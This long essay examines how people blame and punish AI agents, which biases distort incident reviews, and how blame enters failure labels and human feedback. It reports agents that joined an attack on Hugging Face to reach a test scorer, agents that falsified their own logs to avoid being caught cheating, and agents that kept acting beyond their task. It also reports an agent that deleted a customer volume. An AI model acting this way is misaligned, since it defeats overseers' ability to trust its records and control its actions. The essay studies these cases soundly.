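Online participants gave the robot low ratings for both blame and punishment. On scales from 1 to 7, the Americans averaged 3.13 for blame and 2.64 for punishment, and the Dutch averaged 2.59 and 2.18. Blame was no lower than punishment, so these ratings don't show that people wanted to punish the robot without blaming it, which is what the paper's title suggests. "Punish, not blame" refers to a different result: beliefs about the robot's mind helped to predict how much punishment people wanted, but in the main analyses they did not reliably predict blame.

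Even that result is hard to interpret. In one analysis of the American data, people who thought the robot had a greater capacity to feel wanted more punishment. Lee and colleagues read the Dutch data as showing nearly the opposite, that people are more likely to punish a robot that seems unable to feel.

In the laboratory, beliefs about the robot's mind predicted neither blame nor punishment. Lee and colleagues conclude that participants there were unwilling to blame or punish the robot. But they give no average ratings for the laboratory, and the ratings needn't have been low just because these beliefs didn't predict them. Some participants evidently did want punishment, because those whose anger rose more during the session wanted more of it (r = 0.35).

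The setting may still have mattered. People online were anonymous, while those in the laboratory had been greeted by the staff who owned the robot, which could have made them reluctant to condemn it. Sitting opposite the robot may also have made people more sympathetic, and their compassion rose more when it expressed guilt. But the groups also differed in their own choices, with 71 of 106 people in the laboratory saying they would have diverted the train, compared with 27 of 106 in the Dutch online study. With samples this small, chance could also explain why an effect appeared in one study and not in another.

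Someone who reviews an agent failure works from logs and, like Lee's online participants, doesn't meet the agent in person. Unlike them, she usually signs her report. Fincher and Tetlock found that hints of scrutiny restrained people who were punishing humans. The same may be true of people punishing machines, though nobody has tested this with incident reviewers.

### What would satisfy the people harmed

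In *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, Eng and Yam found that people punished machines for wrongdoing but felt less satisfied that they had achieved justice than people who punished humans did. Their later studies replicated only some of these findings, so the difference in satisfaction is likely but not settled.

Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, call the broader problem a satisfaction gap. Victims and the public may remain unsatisfied whether the law punishes the AI, a human in its place or nobody. Unlike Danaher's gap, which depends on nobody deserving punishment, a satisfaction gap could arise even when a developer was plainly at fault and was punished. Ungless and colleagues cite the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that victims can't simply choose to be satisfied by the punishment of someone other than the apparent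 cause of their suffering.

They leave five groups of questions open:

- Would people regard deletion, reassignment or the loss of virtual assets as punishment, and does the answer depend on the harm?
- Does satisfaction follow people's considered opinions or their impulses? In one experiment, participants gave up money so that a computer that had treated them unfairly would get less, though they later recognised that money meant nothing to it.
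- Do findings about robots apply to AI systems without bodies?
- When people blame an AI, do they blame its developer less?
- Does a humanlike design change whom people want to punish, and does punishing an AI make it seem more human?

The question about deletion matters most for AI agents. Ungless and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people don't see switching a robot off as harmful in itself, and suggest people may see deletion the same way. They also ask what would count as the accused when an AI exists in many copies or versions. For example, closing the session that wiped PocketOS's volume would have left every other copy of Claude Opus 4.6 running, while deleting the model would have taken it away from customers who had nothing to do with the incident.

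Lima and colleagues propose a more practical experiment to test whether punishing a manufacturer reduces the wish to punish its machine. It might, because their participants thought that the people and companies involved with the machine deserved punishment too.

### What punishing a machine could achieve

In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, the philosopher Zac Cogley argues that punishing a machine need not be absurd. He imagines future military robots that can tell combatants from civilians, respond to moral criticism and correct themselves after a mistake. These robots would feel no pain, but they would have an internal state he calls "machine guilt", which represents an act as wrong and changes how they choose next time.

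Cogley then considers the usual reasons for punishing people, which are to deter others, restore trust, express condemnation and teach that an act is wrong. He argues that if punishing humans achieves these aims, disabling or destroying a robot in a way that condemns its act could too. Strictly speaking, punishment may require harm, and such a robot can't suffer, so he calls the machine version "punishment*". He sees the lack of suffering as an advantage, because on most defensible views pain is only a means to these aims.

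The argument works best when the aim is to send a message to people. An army can publicly condemn a robot to show soldiers and victims that it takes a killing seriously, whatever the robot registers. The argument works less well when the aim is to teach the robot, as Cogley half concedes, because engineers could build one that corrects itself as soon as somebody tells it that it did wrong. He also limits his argument to robots far more capable of moral judgment than those that existed when he wrote.

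According to Ungless and colleagues, the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch accept that punishing AI could express condemnation and discourage people from building similar systems, but reject it because they think the drawbacks are too great. They would rather name a responsible person in advance who would face liability for an AI's crimes.

### Telling a fix from a penalty

Reviewers rarely write that they want to punish an agent. They recommend deleting, retraining or withdrawing a model, and each of these can be a fix, a penalty or both. A fix makes a repeat of the failure less likely or less harmful. A penalty makes a party worse off because others hold it at fault. The following tests are inferences from the research above, and nobody has tried them on real reviews.

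| Measure | When it is a fix | When it is a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a model | Nobody can run the faulty version again, and its replacement lacks the fault | The deletion expresses condemnation, even if the replacement has the same fault |
| Retraining a model | The new version makes the mistake less often, including on tasks it has not seen | The developer has to bear the expense whether or not the failure rate falls |
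| Withdrawing a model | Customers are safer while engineers look for the cause | The developer loses sales for a set time, whatever the engineers find |

A reviewer can find out which aim she has in mind by changing the facts and asking whether she would still recommend the measure:

- Suppose testers had found the same behaviour before it hurt anyone. A fix would still make sense, but a penalty for the damage would not.
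- Suppose a cheaper change prevented repeats equally well. Someone who wants a fix should accept it.
- Suppose reruns showed that the measure had no effect on the failure rate. Someone who still wants it is probably after a penalty or a public gesture.
- Suppose nobody outside the company would ever hear of it. A fix would work just as well in secret, but condemnation needs an audience.

The end date is another clue to whether a measure is a fix or a penalty. A fix should last until tests show the danger has passed, whereas a penalty usually lasts for a term that somebody considers proportionate to the wrong.

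Suppose a reviewer of the PocketOS deletion recommends that Cursor stop offering Claude Opus 4.6, but investigators rerun the task and find that the replacement model deletes the volume equally often. Withdrawing Opus 4.6 would then protect nobody, while limiting the token to web domains would prevent the deletion with either model. If she still wants Opus 4.6 withdrawn, she probably wants to punish it. But if the replacement never deletes the volume, withdrawal is a reasonable fix even if she recommended it in anger. Her motive is a reason to check the evidence, but it isn't evidence of whether withdrawal would work.

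Withdrawing a model might protect customers and also cost Anthropic enough to make it test the next model more carefully. Each purpose needs its own justification. Reruns can support the first by showing how often the model fails. The second is to deter the company, since the model has no revenue to lose. A reviewer who wants that effect should say she is penalising Anthropic and show what it did wrong, because a failure rate alone doesn't establish that the company was careless.

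## How incident reviews go wrong and what corrects them

Incident reviewers assess whether a company was careless as part of their work, but they can make mistakes long before they reach that question. They gather evidence, reconstruct events, judge what each party could have foreseen, choose which causes to cite, write a report and recommend changes. An early mistake can spread because the people who act on the recommendations often read only the report.

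Nearly all the research on these mistakes comes from experiments in which people judged other people. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into some of the same problems and a few new ones when it reviewed the behaviour of real AI agents. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

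### Looking back from the ending

An investigator usually knows how the incident ended before she opens the first log. This encourages hindsight bias, in which people overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight bias in 1975 in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a journal on health-care safety reprinted in 2003. According to the essay *Hindsight bias*, in one experiment five groups of students read the same account of a little-known conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. They then gave the probability they would have predicted for each of four endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Fischhoff had told four of the groups how the conflict ended, giving each a different ending, so at least three groups had heard something false.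 He told the fifth group nothing about the ending.

Students thought an ending was more likely if they believed it had happened. MediaCat's *I knew it all along* reports an average increase of 11%. A few students even called the reported ending the only possible one, while nobody in the uninformed group did. The effect appeared whether or not the reported ending was true, so the students can't simply have been remembering their history.

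Fischhoff also found that knowing the outcome changed which facts seemed relevant. In a review, this could affect which evidence the investigator collects. Suppose she knows that an agent misused a password. She will probably collect every warning about passwords, and may leave out forty other warnings that the engineers were dealing with that week. Her file will then make the danger look more obvious than it did to the engineers.

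Attempts to repeat the founding experiments on hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists two failures and one success, which had 890 participants. But *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors’ liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020) cites two analyses that pooled many studies and found average effects of d = 0.35 and 0.39 (d is the difference between groups in standard deviations). The bias is probably real and moderate in size, even if the original experiments are hard to repeat.

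### Judging the decision

People who know how a decision turned out can misjudge both what was predictable, which is hindsight bias, and how good the decision was, which is outcome bias. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described outcome bias in 1988. In their experiments, students thought worse of a doctor's decision to operate when the patient died than when he recovered, even though the stated risks were the same.

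Strohmaier and colleagues tested both biases on professionals who investigate bankrupt companies. They recruited 1,729 insolvency specialists for two studies and analysed the answers of the 1,469 who had spent long enough reading the case. About half were lawyers, and participants averaged about 21 years of experience. The case described a new chief executive with a risky plan to rescue a struggling company. Some participants read the case without an ending, and others read that the company went bankrupt.

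| Study | Judgment | No ending | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | How bad the plan was (1 to 11) | 4.83 | 6.19 |
| First | Chance of bankruptcy | 48% | 52% |
| First | Chief executive's legal responsibility (1 to 7) | 2.39 | 2.82 |
| Second | How bad the plan was (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 4.46 |
| Second | Chance of bankruptcy | 34% | 42% |
| Second | Chief executive's legal responsibility (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.32 (no reliable difference) |

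In the second study, a third group, who read that the company survived, rated the plan 2.53. Readers judged the same plan fairly good or slightly bad depending on how it ended.

In the first study, participants who knew about the bankruptcy were told to ignore it when estimating how likely it had been. Their estimates were still about four points higher. The gap is small, but it suggests that telling reviewers to disregard the outcome won't fully correct their judgment.

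The second study found no bias in judgments of legal responsibility, but this is weak evidence that professionals can avoid it, because both groups had the bankruptcy in mind. The no-ending group had read about it as a hypothetical ending before answering the legal questions. Earlier research on judges is also mixed. In one experiment, judges managed to ignore what a police search had found when deciding whether the police had good reason to search.

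A bankruptcy is some evidence that a plan was worse than it looked, so a lawyer may reasonably lower her opinion of the plan. She makes a mistake if she assumes the chief executive could have seen the weakness in advance.

Strohmaier and colleagues also looked for signs that the wish to punish caused the bias. They used belief in free will as a stand-in for that wish, because people who believe in it more strongly tend to be more punitive. In both studies, the bankruptcy lowered opinions of the plan almost twice as much among the stronger believers. Belief in free will made no such difference when the company survived and there was nobody to punish. This pattern fits Alicke's idea of blame validation, but directly measuring how much participants wanted to punish the chief executive would provide better evidence.

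### Choosing a cause

Investigators also have to decide which causes mattered most, and experience may make them worse at it. MacLean and Dror (2023), in *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators*, gave professional investigators and undergraduates a summary of a workplace accident, written so that the evidence pointed equally to a worker and a tyre. Both groups attributed the accident more to the worker than to the tyre.

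MacLean and Dror combined their results with those of two earlier studies that used the same summary, and found that this human-error bias was much larger in the professionals (d = 0.97) than in the students (d = 0.32). Yet the professionals were confident in their conclusions and believed they had been objective, so a reviewer's own sense of fairness is a poor check on her work.

The professionals can be defended on the grounds that they had seen many accidents and knew that people often cause them. It is reasonable to consult past cases when the evidence is evenly balanced, but the investigators who recorded those cases may have had the same bias. *Accident Report Interpretation* (Heraghty, Dekker and Rae, 2018) traces part of the field's focus on human error to the safety writer Heinrich, who declared that it causes 88% of accidents. An investigator who learns that figure and then finds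 human error in most of her own cases will seem to have confirmed it.

Past cases also can't show what happened in this one. An investigator whose evidence is evenly balanced should look for more, perhaps by testing the tyre.

### Writing the report

Even a careful investigation can mislead readers if the written account is poor. Heraghty and colleagues gave each of 93 construction-company staff one of three reports on the same real accident and asked them each to propose three corrective actions.

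| Style of report | Proposals aimed at the people involved | Of which, punishment |
|---|---|---|
| A single story focused on people's errors | 27 of 98 | 4 |
| An analysis of strengths and weaknesses in areas such as tools, staffing and the work environment | 8 of 100 | 0 |
| Each person's own account, including contradictions | 5 of 97 | 0 |

Most proposals in every group were for changes to the system, such as the workplace or its procedures. But readers of the single story proposed more than three times as many actions aimed at people as either of the other groups did.

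It is hard to tell whether the report's style or the facts in it caused this. The single story was the company's original report with identifying details removed. Heraghty wrote the other two for the experiment and included background that the original left out. Heraghty and colleagues reply that a style largely determines which facts an author collects, so the two go together in practice. That is a fair point about real reports, but the experiment still can't show that rewording a finished report would help. The four calls for punishment are also too few to support a strong conclusion, since each participant made about three proposals and all four could have come from two people.

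An experiment by Thibodeau and Boroditsky, which Heraghty and colleagues describe, gives better evidence on wording alone. People read about rising crime in an invented city and suggested what to do. They proposed more law enforcement when crime was described as a "beast" and more social reform when it was described as a "virus". A report that describes an agent as "rogue" might similarly make readers want to restrain the agent rather than fix the permissions it used, though neither experiment tested this.

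### Which remedies for hindsight work

Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten experiments, most of them to test remedies, with 2,043 participants. In their main story, Ms Russel, a farmer, houses her strawberry pickers near a river that flooded two years earlier. She took precautions in previous years, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead. In one ending, the river stays low. In the other, a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

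People who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely and Ms Russel more negligent, and they blamed her more and wanted more punishment. Further analysis suggested that the deaths increased blame mainly by making the flood seem more foreseeable, and so Ms Russel more negligent. But about two-thirds of the effect on punishment came directly from the deaths themselves.

These differences would not be errors if people believed the ending should count. To find out whether they do, Kneer and Skoczeń showed another 84 people both endings side by side, with a different farmer in each. About four in five gave the two floods practically the same probability, and about as many judged the farmers equally negligent. Only about half thought both farmers deserved the same punishment. So most people don't think the ending should affect judgments of probability or negligence, but many think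 it should affect the penalty.

The researchers then tried three remedies with new participants:

- Some estimated the chance of a flood before they learned the ending, then estimated it again afterwards.
- Some read both possible endings before learning which one had happened.
- Some read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%.

The figures below show how much the fatal ending still changed people's judgments, in standard deviations.

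| Remedy | Probability of a flood | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimating first | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Reading both endings | Not significant | Not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| The expert's 5% | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Estimating first helped so little that the improvement could have been chance. Reading both endings and hearing from an expert each roughly halved the effects on blame and punishment, and left no reliable effect on probability or negligence. Some bias may have remained, because the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of 0.28 on negligence, which would still matter. A second story, about a driver who speeds through an intersection, gave similar results, although estimating first worked somewhat better there. None of the remedies removed the effect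 on punishment in either story.

More than half of the participants who read the expert's figure still gave the flood a probability above 5%. A real expert would also usually know the outcome, and might overestimate the risk for the same reason as everyone else. A figure written down before the event is safer, and for an AI agent, the developer's tests before release may contain one. A failure rate from later reruns can't show what anyone knew beforehand.

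Participants in the experiment on estimating first changed their estimates once they knew the ending. A review team could instead rely on estimates from people who never learn it, though nobody has tested this on agent failures. The team would give a reviewer the agent's transcript up to the damaging command and ask how risky the next step looked. It would also mix in transcripts of runs that ended well, so that the reviewer couldn't assume that every run ended badly. Some lawyers have proposed something similar for courts: splitting a trial into stages, which can keep evidence about the damage away from whoever is judging the conduct.

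### Blameless review

Correcting for hindsight bias helps reviewers judge the evidence they have, but some evidence exists only in people's memories. An engineer may be the only person who knows why she gave an agent a permission. If telling the truth could get her fired, she has a strong reason to keep quiet.

In a blameless review, the organisation promises not to use the inquiry to punish anyone. Investigators ask how each action made sense to the person at the time and which conditions allowed it to do harm. Heraghty and colleagues recommend this kind of approach. They argue that punishment is the greatest obstacle to learning from mistakes, because workers who fear retribution report fewer of them. They write that the chief executive of such a company learns of problems only after somebody is seriously injured.

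The argument is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because it measured what readers recommend, not what workers disclose. Counting reports wouldn't settle it either, since a rise could mean that people were being more honest or making more mistakes. A good test would compare similar teams with and without the promise and count serious accidents as well as reports.

The main objection to blameless reviews is that they can hide negligence. Suppose a manager reads three warnings that an agent is deleting customers' files and keeps it running to meet a sales target. A report that mentions only "schedule pressure" would be true but would leave out the manager's decision to keep the agent running, which the customers have a right to know about. The danger is greatest when a company reviews itself, because its leaders can call the review blameless and never ask what they did wrong. Letting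 people off may also provoke a harsher reaction later, if Tetlock is right that people become more punitive when they think violators are escaping punishment.

A company can meet part of this objection by investigating fault separately, with different investigators and a chance for the accused to reply. The blameless review would still record when the manager read the warnings, but would leave the verdict to the other inquiry. The company can also limit the promise in advance, for instance by protecting people who report their own mistakes but not those who destroy records.

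This doesn't fully solve the problem. People will have reason to keep quiet again if the second inquiry can use everything they admitted in the first, but if it can't, it may be unable to prove serious negligence. An organisation has to decide which of these risks to accept, and may reasonably decide differently for a failed test than for a death.

### When the actor is an agent

An AI agent has no job or reputation to protect, so investigators can criticise it without frightening it into silence, but its record may still be unreliable. METR found that many of OpenAI's agents wanted to alter the record of their own actions because they believed an automated scorer would read it and fail them for cheating. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them obvious small-scale tests. Developers who penalise agents for what their logs reveal could encourage the same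 behaviour, though this is an inference, since METR studied agents trying to pass a test, not agents in training after a review. The possibility is still a good reason to keep the main record where the agent can't change it.

Engineers chose the agent's permissions, managers approved its release, and the companies involved may face lawsuits. They all have reason to fear blame, and they control most of the evidence. METR's investigators wrote that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but their admission shows that fear of blame can influence a review even when no individual employee is at risk, because the company can refuse to let investigators in next time.

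People have more to lose than the agent does, so everyone may find it convenient to write "the model got it wrong" and stop there. This is the opposite error to blaming a person too quickly. A blameless review may even encourage it, because naming the model seems to accuse nobody. For example, the AI Incident Database lists the cause of the PocketOS deletion only as "AI".

The statement may well be true, but it gives engineers little to fix. Suppose an agent sends a medical file to the wrong patient because two patients share a name. The investigators still need to find out why the agent could send files without checking a date of birth, whether anyone had tested it on such cases and, if so, who saw the results. The answers might lead to a better model, an extra check or a decision not to use an agent for this task.

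Nobody has shown that investigators favour model error as an explanation, as the professionals in MacLean and Dror's study favoured human error. Researchers could test this by adapting that experiment, giving investigators a summary in which the evidence points equally to a model's mistake and to an engineer's choice of permissions. If most investigators chose the model's mistake, their bias would be the opposite of the one MacLean and Dror found, and advice to "look beyond human error" could make it worse.

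### How METR separated conduct, motive and fault

The Hugging Face break-in happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. A team of three spent six days at OpenAI and answered seven questions they had agreed on in advance. The table groups their findings.

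| Question | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do? | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | About 1,200 agents communicated against OpenAI's intentions, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Why did they join? | Reasoning that 100 agents wrote around the time they joined | 97 showed interest in information about the scorer, or access to it |
| Did the test contribute? | The tasks and the agents' responses to them | Many tasks were impossible, which led agents to look for ways to cheat |
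| Were OpenAI's safeguards adequate? | Outside the agreed scope | None |

The team checked how complete its evidence of the agents' conduct was by picking 100 of their messages at random and trying to trace each to a transcript. It concluded that the agents whose transcripts it had collected had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. The report acknowledges that many transcripts had small gaps.

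To judge motive, the team relied on what agents wrote as they worked, which is imperfect evidence but better than an apology afterwards. An agent could have several motives, and of the 100 agents, 89 also showed interest in solutions to their tasks or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The team's best estimate was that about 60 mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, but it had no time to check the classifications in detail. Hiding the answers better might have been enough if the agents had mainly wanted to steal them, but agents that want to fool the scorer are a reason to protect the scorer and remove impossible tasks.

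The report also describes what the agents understood without blaming anyone. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task but usually continued anyway. This may alarm readers, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI should have expected it.

The impossible tasks were a cause that didn't imply anyone was at fault. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the way the task requires, and METR notes that this was unintentional. OpenAI could remove those tasks without deciding who was to blame.

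OpenAI's own technical report set out to explain why the safeguards had failed, and the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) listed among the main takeaways that OpenAI had not known its agents were attacking Hugging Face. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Separating conduct from fault kept METR's findings clear, but it left OpenAI to investigate the question on which it had the most to lose. Someone who read only METR's report could easily conclude that the model was at fault.

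Several readers objected to these terms in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. One complained that the scope was far too narrow, and another that a report is not independent if OpenAI can redact it. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This partly answers the complaint about redaction but doesn't address the scope.

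The same discussion contains a small example of how to correct for hindsight. The agents had put great effort into getting past a check on how they obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. One commenter said the agents had "confabulated" the check. Another pointed out that ExploitGym's published code included one, and the first commenter then agreed that the agents' inference had been reasonable, though wrong.

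METR's team had too much material to read, so it gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. These AI analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. When the team asked another to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the action. Because this bias favours leniency, a review that relies on AI analysts may need people to look for excuses the analysts accepted too easily. The team checked what it could by hand but warned that it had probably missed some errors.

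One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot", but published this personal judgment separately, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Readers can disagree with it and still use the report's evidence.

The team could not test its conclusions about causes by rerunning the tasks with the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated that model after the incident and blocked even its own researchers from using it. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could give the model only solvable tasks and see whether it still tried to cheat.

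## How blame enters labels and feedback on agent mistakes

Most agent failures get a less thorough review than METR's. Usually, somebody reads the log of a failed run and labels what went wrong, or a rater compares two runs and picks the better one. Engineers use the labels to decide which part of a system to repair, and developers use the ratings as feedback to train the model, so a misplaced judgment can change an agent even if nobody writes a report. The research on labels uses logs of real AI agents working on test problems, while the research on feedback mostly uses games and simulations.

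### Labels that name one agent and one step

Some AI systems divide a task among several agents, such as a planner, a web searcher and a checker. When the system fails, an annotator can write a failure attribution label, which records which agent and which step caused the failure. Researchers use these labels to test whether software can find the agent and step at fault by itself.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 systems that tried to answer real-world questions, often by searching the web. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures. For each one, they had to name one responsible agent and one decisive step, and explain the mistake.

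If several agents had made mistakes, the annotation guide required annotators to choose the one with the most serious mistake. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to "decide one single agent". Zhang and colleagues put the same instruction in the prompts for the language models they tested as automatic judges, so in such a case a model could score a point only by picking the same agent as the experts.

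A single answer is easy to score and gives an engineer somewhere to start. But it can record a finding of fault when annotators can't tell who was at fault. It can also exaggerate small differences in opinion, as it did when Alicke's students had to name a single cause. And annotators have to name an agent even if they believe the cause lies elsewhere, such as a website that didn't have the information or a designer who gave no agent the job of checking.

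The experts marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain, depending on the person, and discussed those cases until everyone agreed. The entries described in the paper contain the agent, the step and the explanation, but not whether the experts had been unsure.

Zhang and colleagues also formally define a decisive error. An agent's mistaken action in a failed run is decisive if replacing it with a correct one makes the run succeed, with the earlier steps left alone and the later ones adjusted to be correct too. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest is the decisive error.

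This rule can conflict with the guide. Suppose a planner forgets one of the user's requirements at step 2, and a coding agent deletes the results at step 9. The planner's mistake is the earliest, but most people would call the deletion more serious. The definition also favours early mistakes, because correcting a mistake under it means correcting everything that follows as well. The planner's mistake therefore qualifies, even though the deletion alone would have ruined the run. The experts chose their labels by reading logs and revisiting websites, so a label records what an expert thinks would have saved the run.

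### Two definitions of the responsible agent

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents another collection, TraceElephant, of 220 failed runs from three systems. Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote, but TraceElephant also includes what each agent received, such as instructions, earlier messages and tool results. This matters when an agent gives a wrong answer because it was given wrong information. Chen and colleagues found that developers cannot reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone in at least 21% of Who&When's cases, although all of those cases have labels.

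Chen and colleagues also define responsibility differently. They look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, taking each agent's role into account. Suppose a searcher invents a fact at step 4, and a verifier, whose job is to catch such errors, approves it at step 6. Under their definition, the verifier is responsible because the team could have recovered until then. Under Who&When's formal rule, the searcher is responsible because correcting the invented fact would have saved the run.

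Both answers are defensible, because the searcher caused the error and the verifier failed in its duty to stop it. Choosing the verifier is closer to how people assign blame for unintended harm in Malle's Path Model. But an engineer who reads the label as "repair this agent" will repair a different agent depending on which answer the reviewer gave.

The answer also depends on how engineers divide a system into parts. One system in TraceElephant is a single agent for software work, but annotators treat its planning, coordination and tool-use modules as separate candidates. A small robot study, *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026), suggests that such divisions affect people's judgments. Participants watched one robot that appeared to have either one identity, called Ping, or two, called Ping and Pong. After a sorting mistake, all 12 people who saw only Ping blamed Ping. With two identities, 8 of 12 blamed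 Pong alone when the two had a "split" embodiment, and 8 of 12 blamed both when they had a shared one. The difference between the split and shared groups was not significant in a second task, and with a dozen people per group it may not be reliable.

### What agreement between annotators proves

Before discussing their labels, TraceElephant's three annotators reached an agreement of 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step. These figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much people disagreed with how much they would have disagreed by chance:

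α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. An alpha of 0.72 therefore means that the annotators disagreed 28% as much as expected by chance, not that they agreed on 72% of cases. Agreement on steps was lower, perhaps because a run has many more steps than agents and a mistake can develop over several steps. Alpha can only be calculated from runs that at least two people labeled, but the paper describes the annotators dividing the runs evenly among themselves and doesn't specify how many runs overlapped, so it is unclear what the figures cover.

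This level of agreement is good evidence that the labels aren't just one person's whim, but not that they are correct, because people with the same guide and training can make the same mistake. MacLean and Dror's professional investigators leaned toward human error when the evidence was evenly balanced, and a group of them might have agreed closely with one another. Forcing annotators to name an agent could even raise agreement if they all choose the most active one whenever they are unsure.

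The annotators in both collections reached a consensus on the final labels after hearing one another's arguments. Their agreement was no longer independent, so it is weaker evidence that the labels are correct than it seems.

Rerunning the task is a better test. Chen and colleagues had software suggest up to three suspect steps, replay the run to each one, change the input to prevent the supposed mistake, and watch the next three steps. This raised the software's accuracy at identifying the faulty step only slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%. Accuracy here means matching the experts' labels, so any mistake the experts shared would count as the right answer.

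They watched only three steps partly because they had found that many failures come from flaws in the system's design, and correcting one step may not overcome those flaws. In those cases, the most useful repair may be to something not on the annotator's list. A better form would let annotators answer "no agent", "several agents" or "the design", and keep their original disagreements.

Blame can enter these labels simply because annotators are asked on the form to name a culprit. Neither paper suggests that the annotators were angry or wanted to punish an agent.

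### Corrections after a delayed loss

A user often has to correct an agent without studying a log, and may learn the result long after the mistake. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) examined this kind of correction with a naval battle game. Each of 26 players commanded five aircraft with the help of two AI advisers. One recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's own carrier, and the other how many should attack the enemy's. In each of six games, players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and then saw a final score.

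The timing of the defence had the largest effect on the score. Players did best when they sent defenders late and gradually, but the defence adviser favoured sending them immediately and together. The timing of the attack mattered less. Yet players who kept the same defence often switched from an early attack to a late one after a bad game, and did so much less often after a good one (p = 0.002). Players who had been following both advisers and made this switch were overruling the attack adviser while still following the defence adviser, whose advice hurt their score more.

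Parakh and Feigh conclude that players attributed their losses to the wrong decisions. They inferred this from how people played, without asking them what was at fault. A player who held back an attack to keep aircraft in reserve may have understood that the defence was weak, as Parakh and Feigh themselves suggest. The experiment also had no version of the game with immediate feedback on each decision, and players could watch a running score. It therefore shows that people corrected the wrong thing, but not that delayed feedback caused them to.

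In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026) gave people choices that produced both immediate and delayed information about rewards. People gave less weight to the delayed information, although they received all the money at the end of the study and had no reason to treat the two differently.

The same thing could easily happen with an AI agent. Suppose a coding agent skips a backup at step 3 and overwrites an important file at step 40. The user discovers the loss the next day and gives a thumbs-down to the last message, which is the agent's apology. If the developer trains the model on that rating, the training may affect how the model apologizes more than whether it makes backups.

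### How human feedback trains a model

Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show raters pairs of answers, or pairs of recorded runs, and ask which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Finally, the developers train the original model to produce answers with high scores. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the choices.

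In its basic form, the training uses the rater's choice but not her reason for it. A rater who rejects a run out of anger at the agent provides the same data as one who rejects it after carefully weighing the risks.

Some choices may not reflect a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often invent an answer on the spot or interpret the same question differently. Removing the most inconsistent raters from the paper's data changed the majority verdict on what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of raters clearly matters, but this result can't show whether the inconsistent ones were punitive, confused or bored.

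### Punishment as a message

People often use rewards and punishments to tell a learner something, and a learner that only tries to collect rewards can miss the message. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, gives the example of a dog called Fido. His owner wants him to follow a path into the house and stay off the flowerbeds, so she gives him a biscuit for every step in the right direction. Fido will end up indoors if he takes each biscuit to mean "yes, that way", but if he only wants biscuits, he can walk back and forth along the path and never go in.

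This is a positive reward cycle, a loop that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain. Suppose Fido earns 1 point for a step forward and loses half a point for a step back. Every round trip earns him half a point, and he can repeat it for as long as he likes, while going indoors ends the game. The owner could break the loop by rewarding Fido only for going indoors, or by punishing backward steps more heavily.

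Ho and colleagues asked 39 people to help train a school of virtual dogs, to find out which kind of learner people have in mind. Each person saw 24 separate moves on a grid of nine tiles and responded to each with anything from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Thirty-six of them gave feedback that created at least one loop a reward-seeking dog could exploit. One loop led up the path and back to the start through the forbidden garden. It earned the dog an average of 1.20 points, on a scale where treats counted as 1 and a shock as −1.

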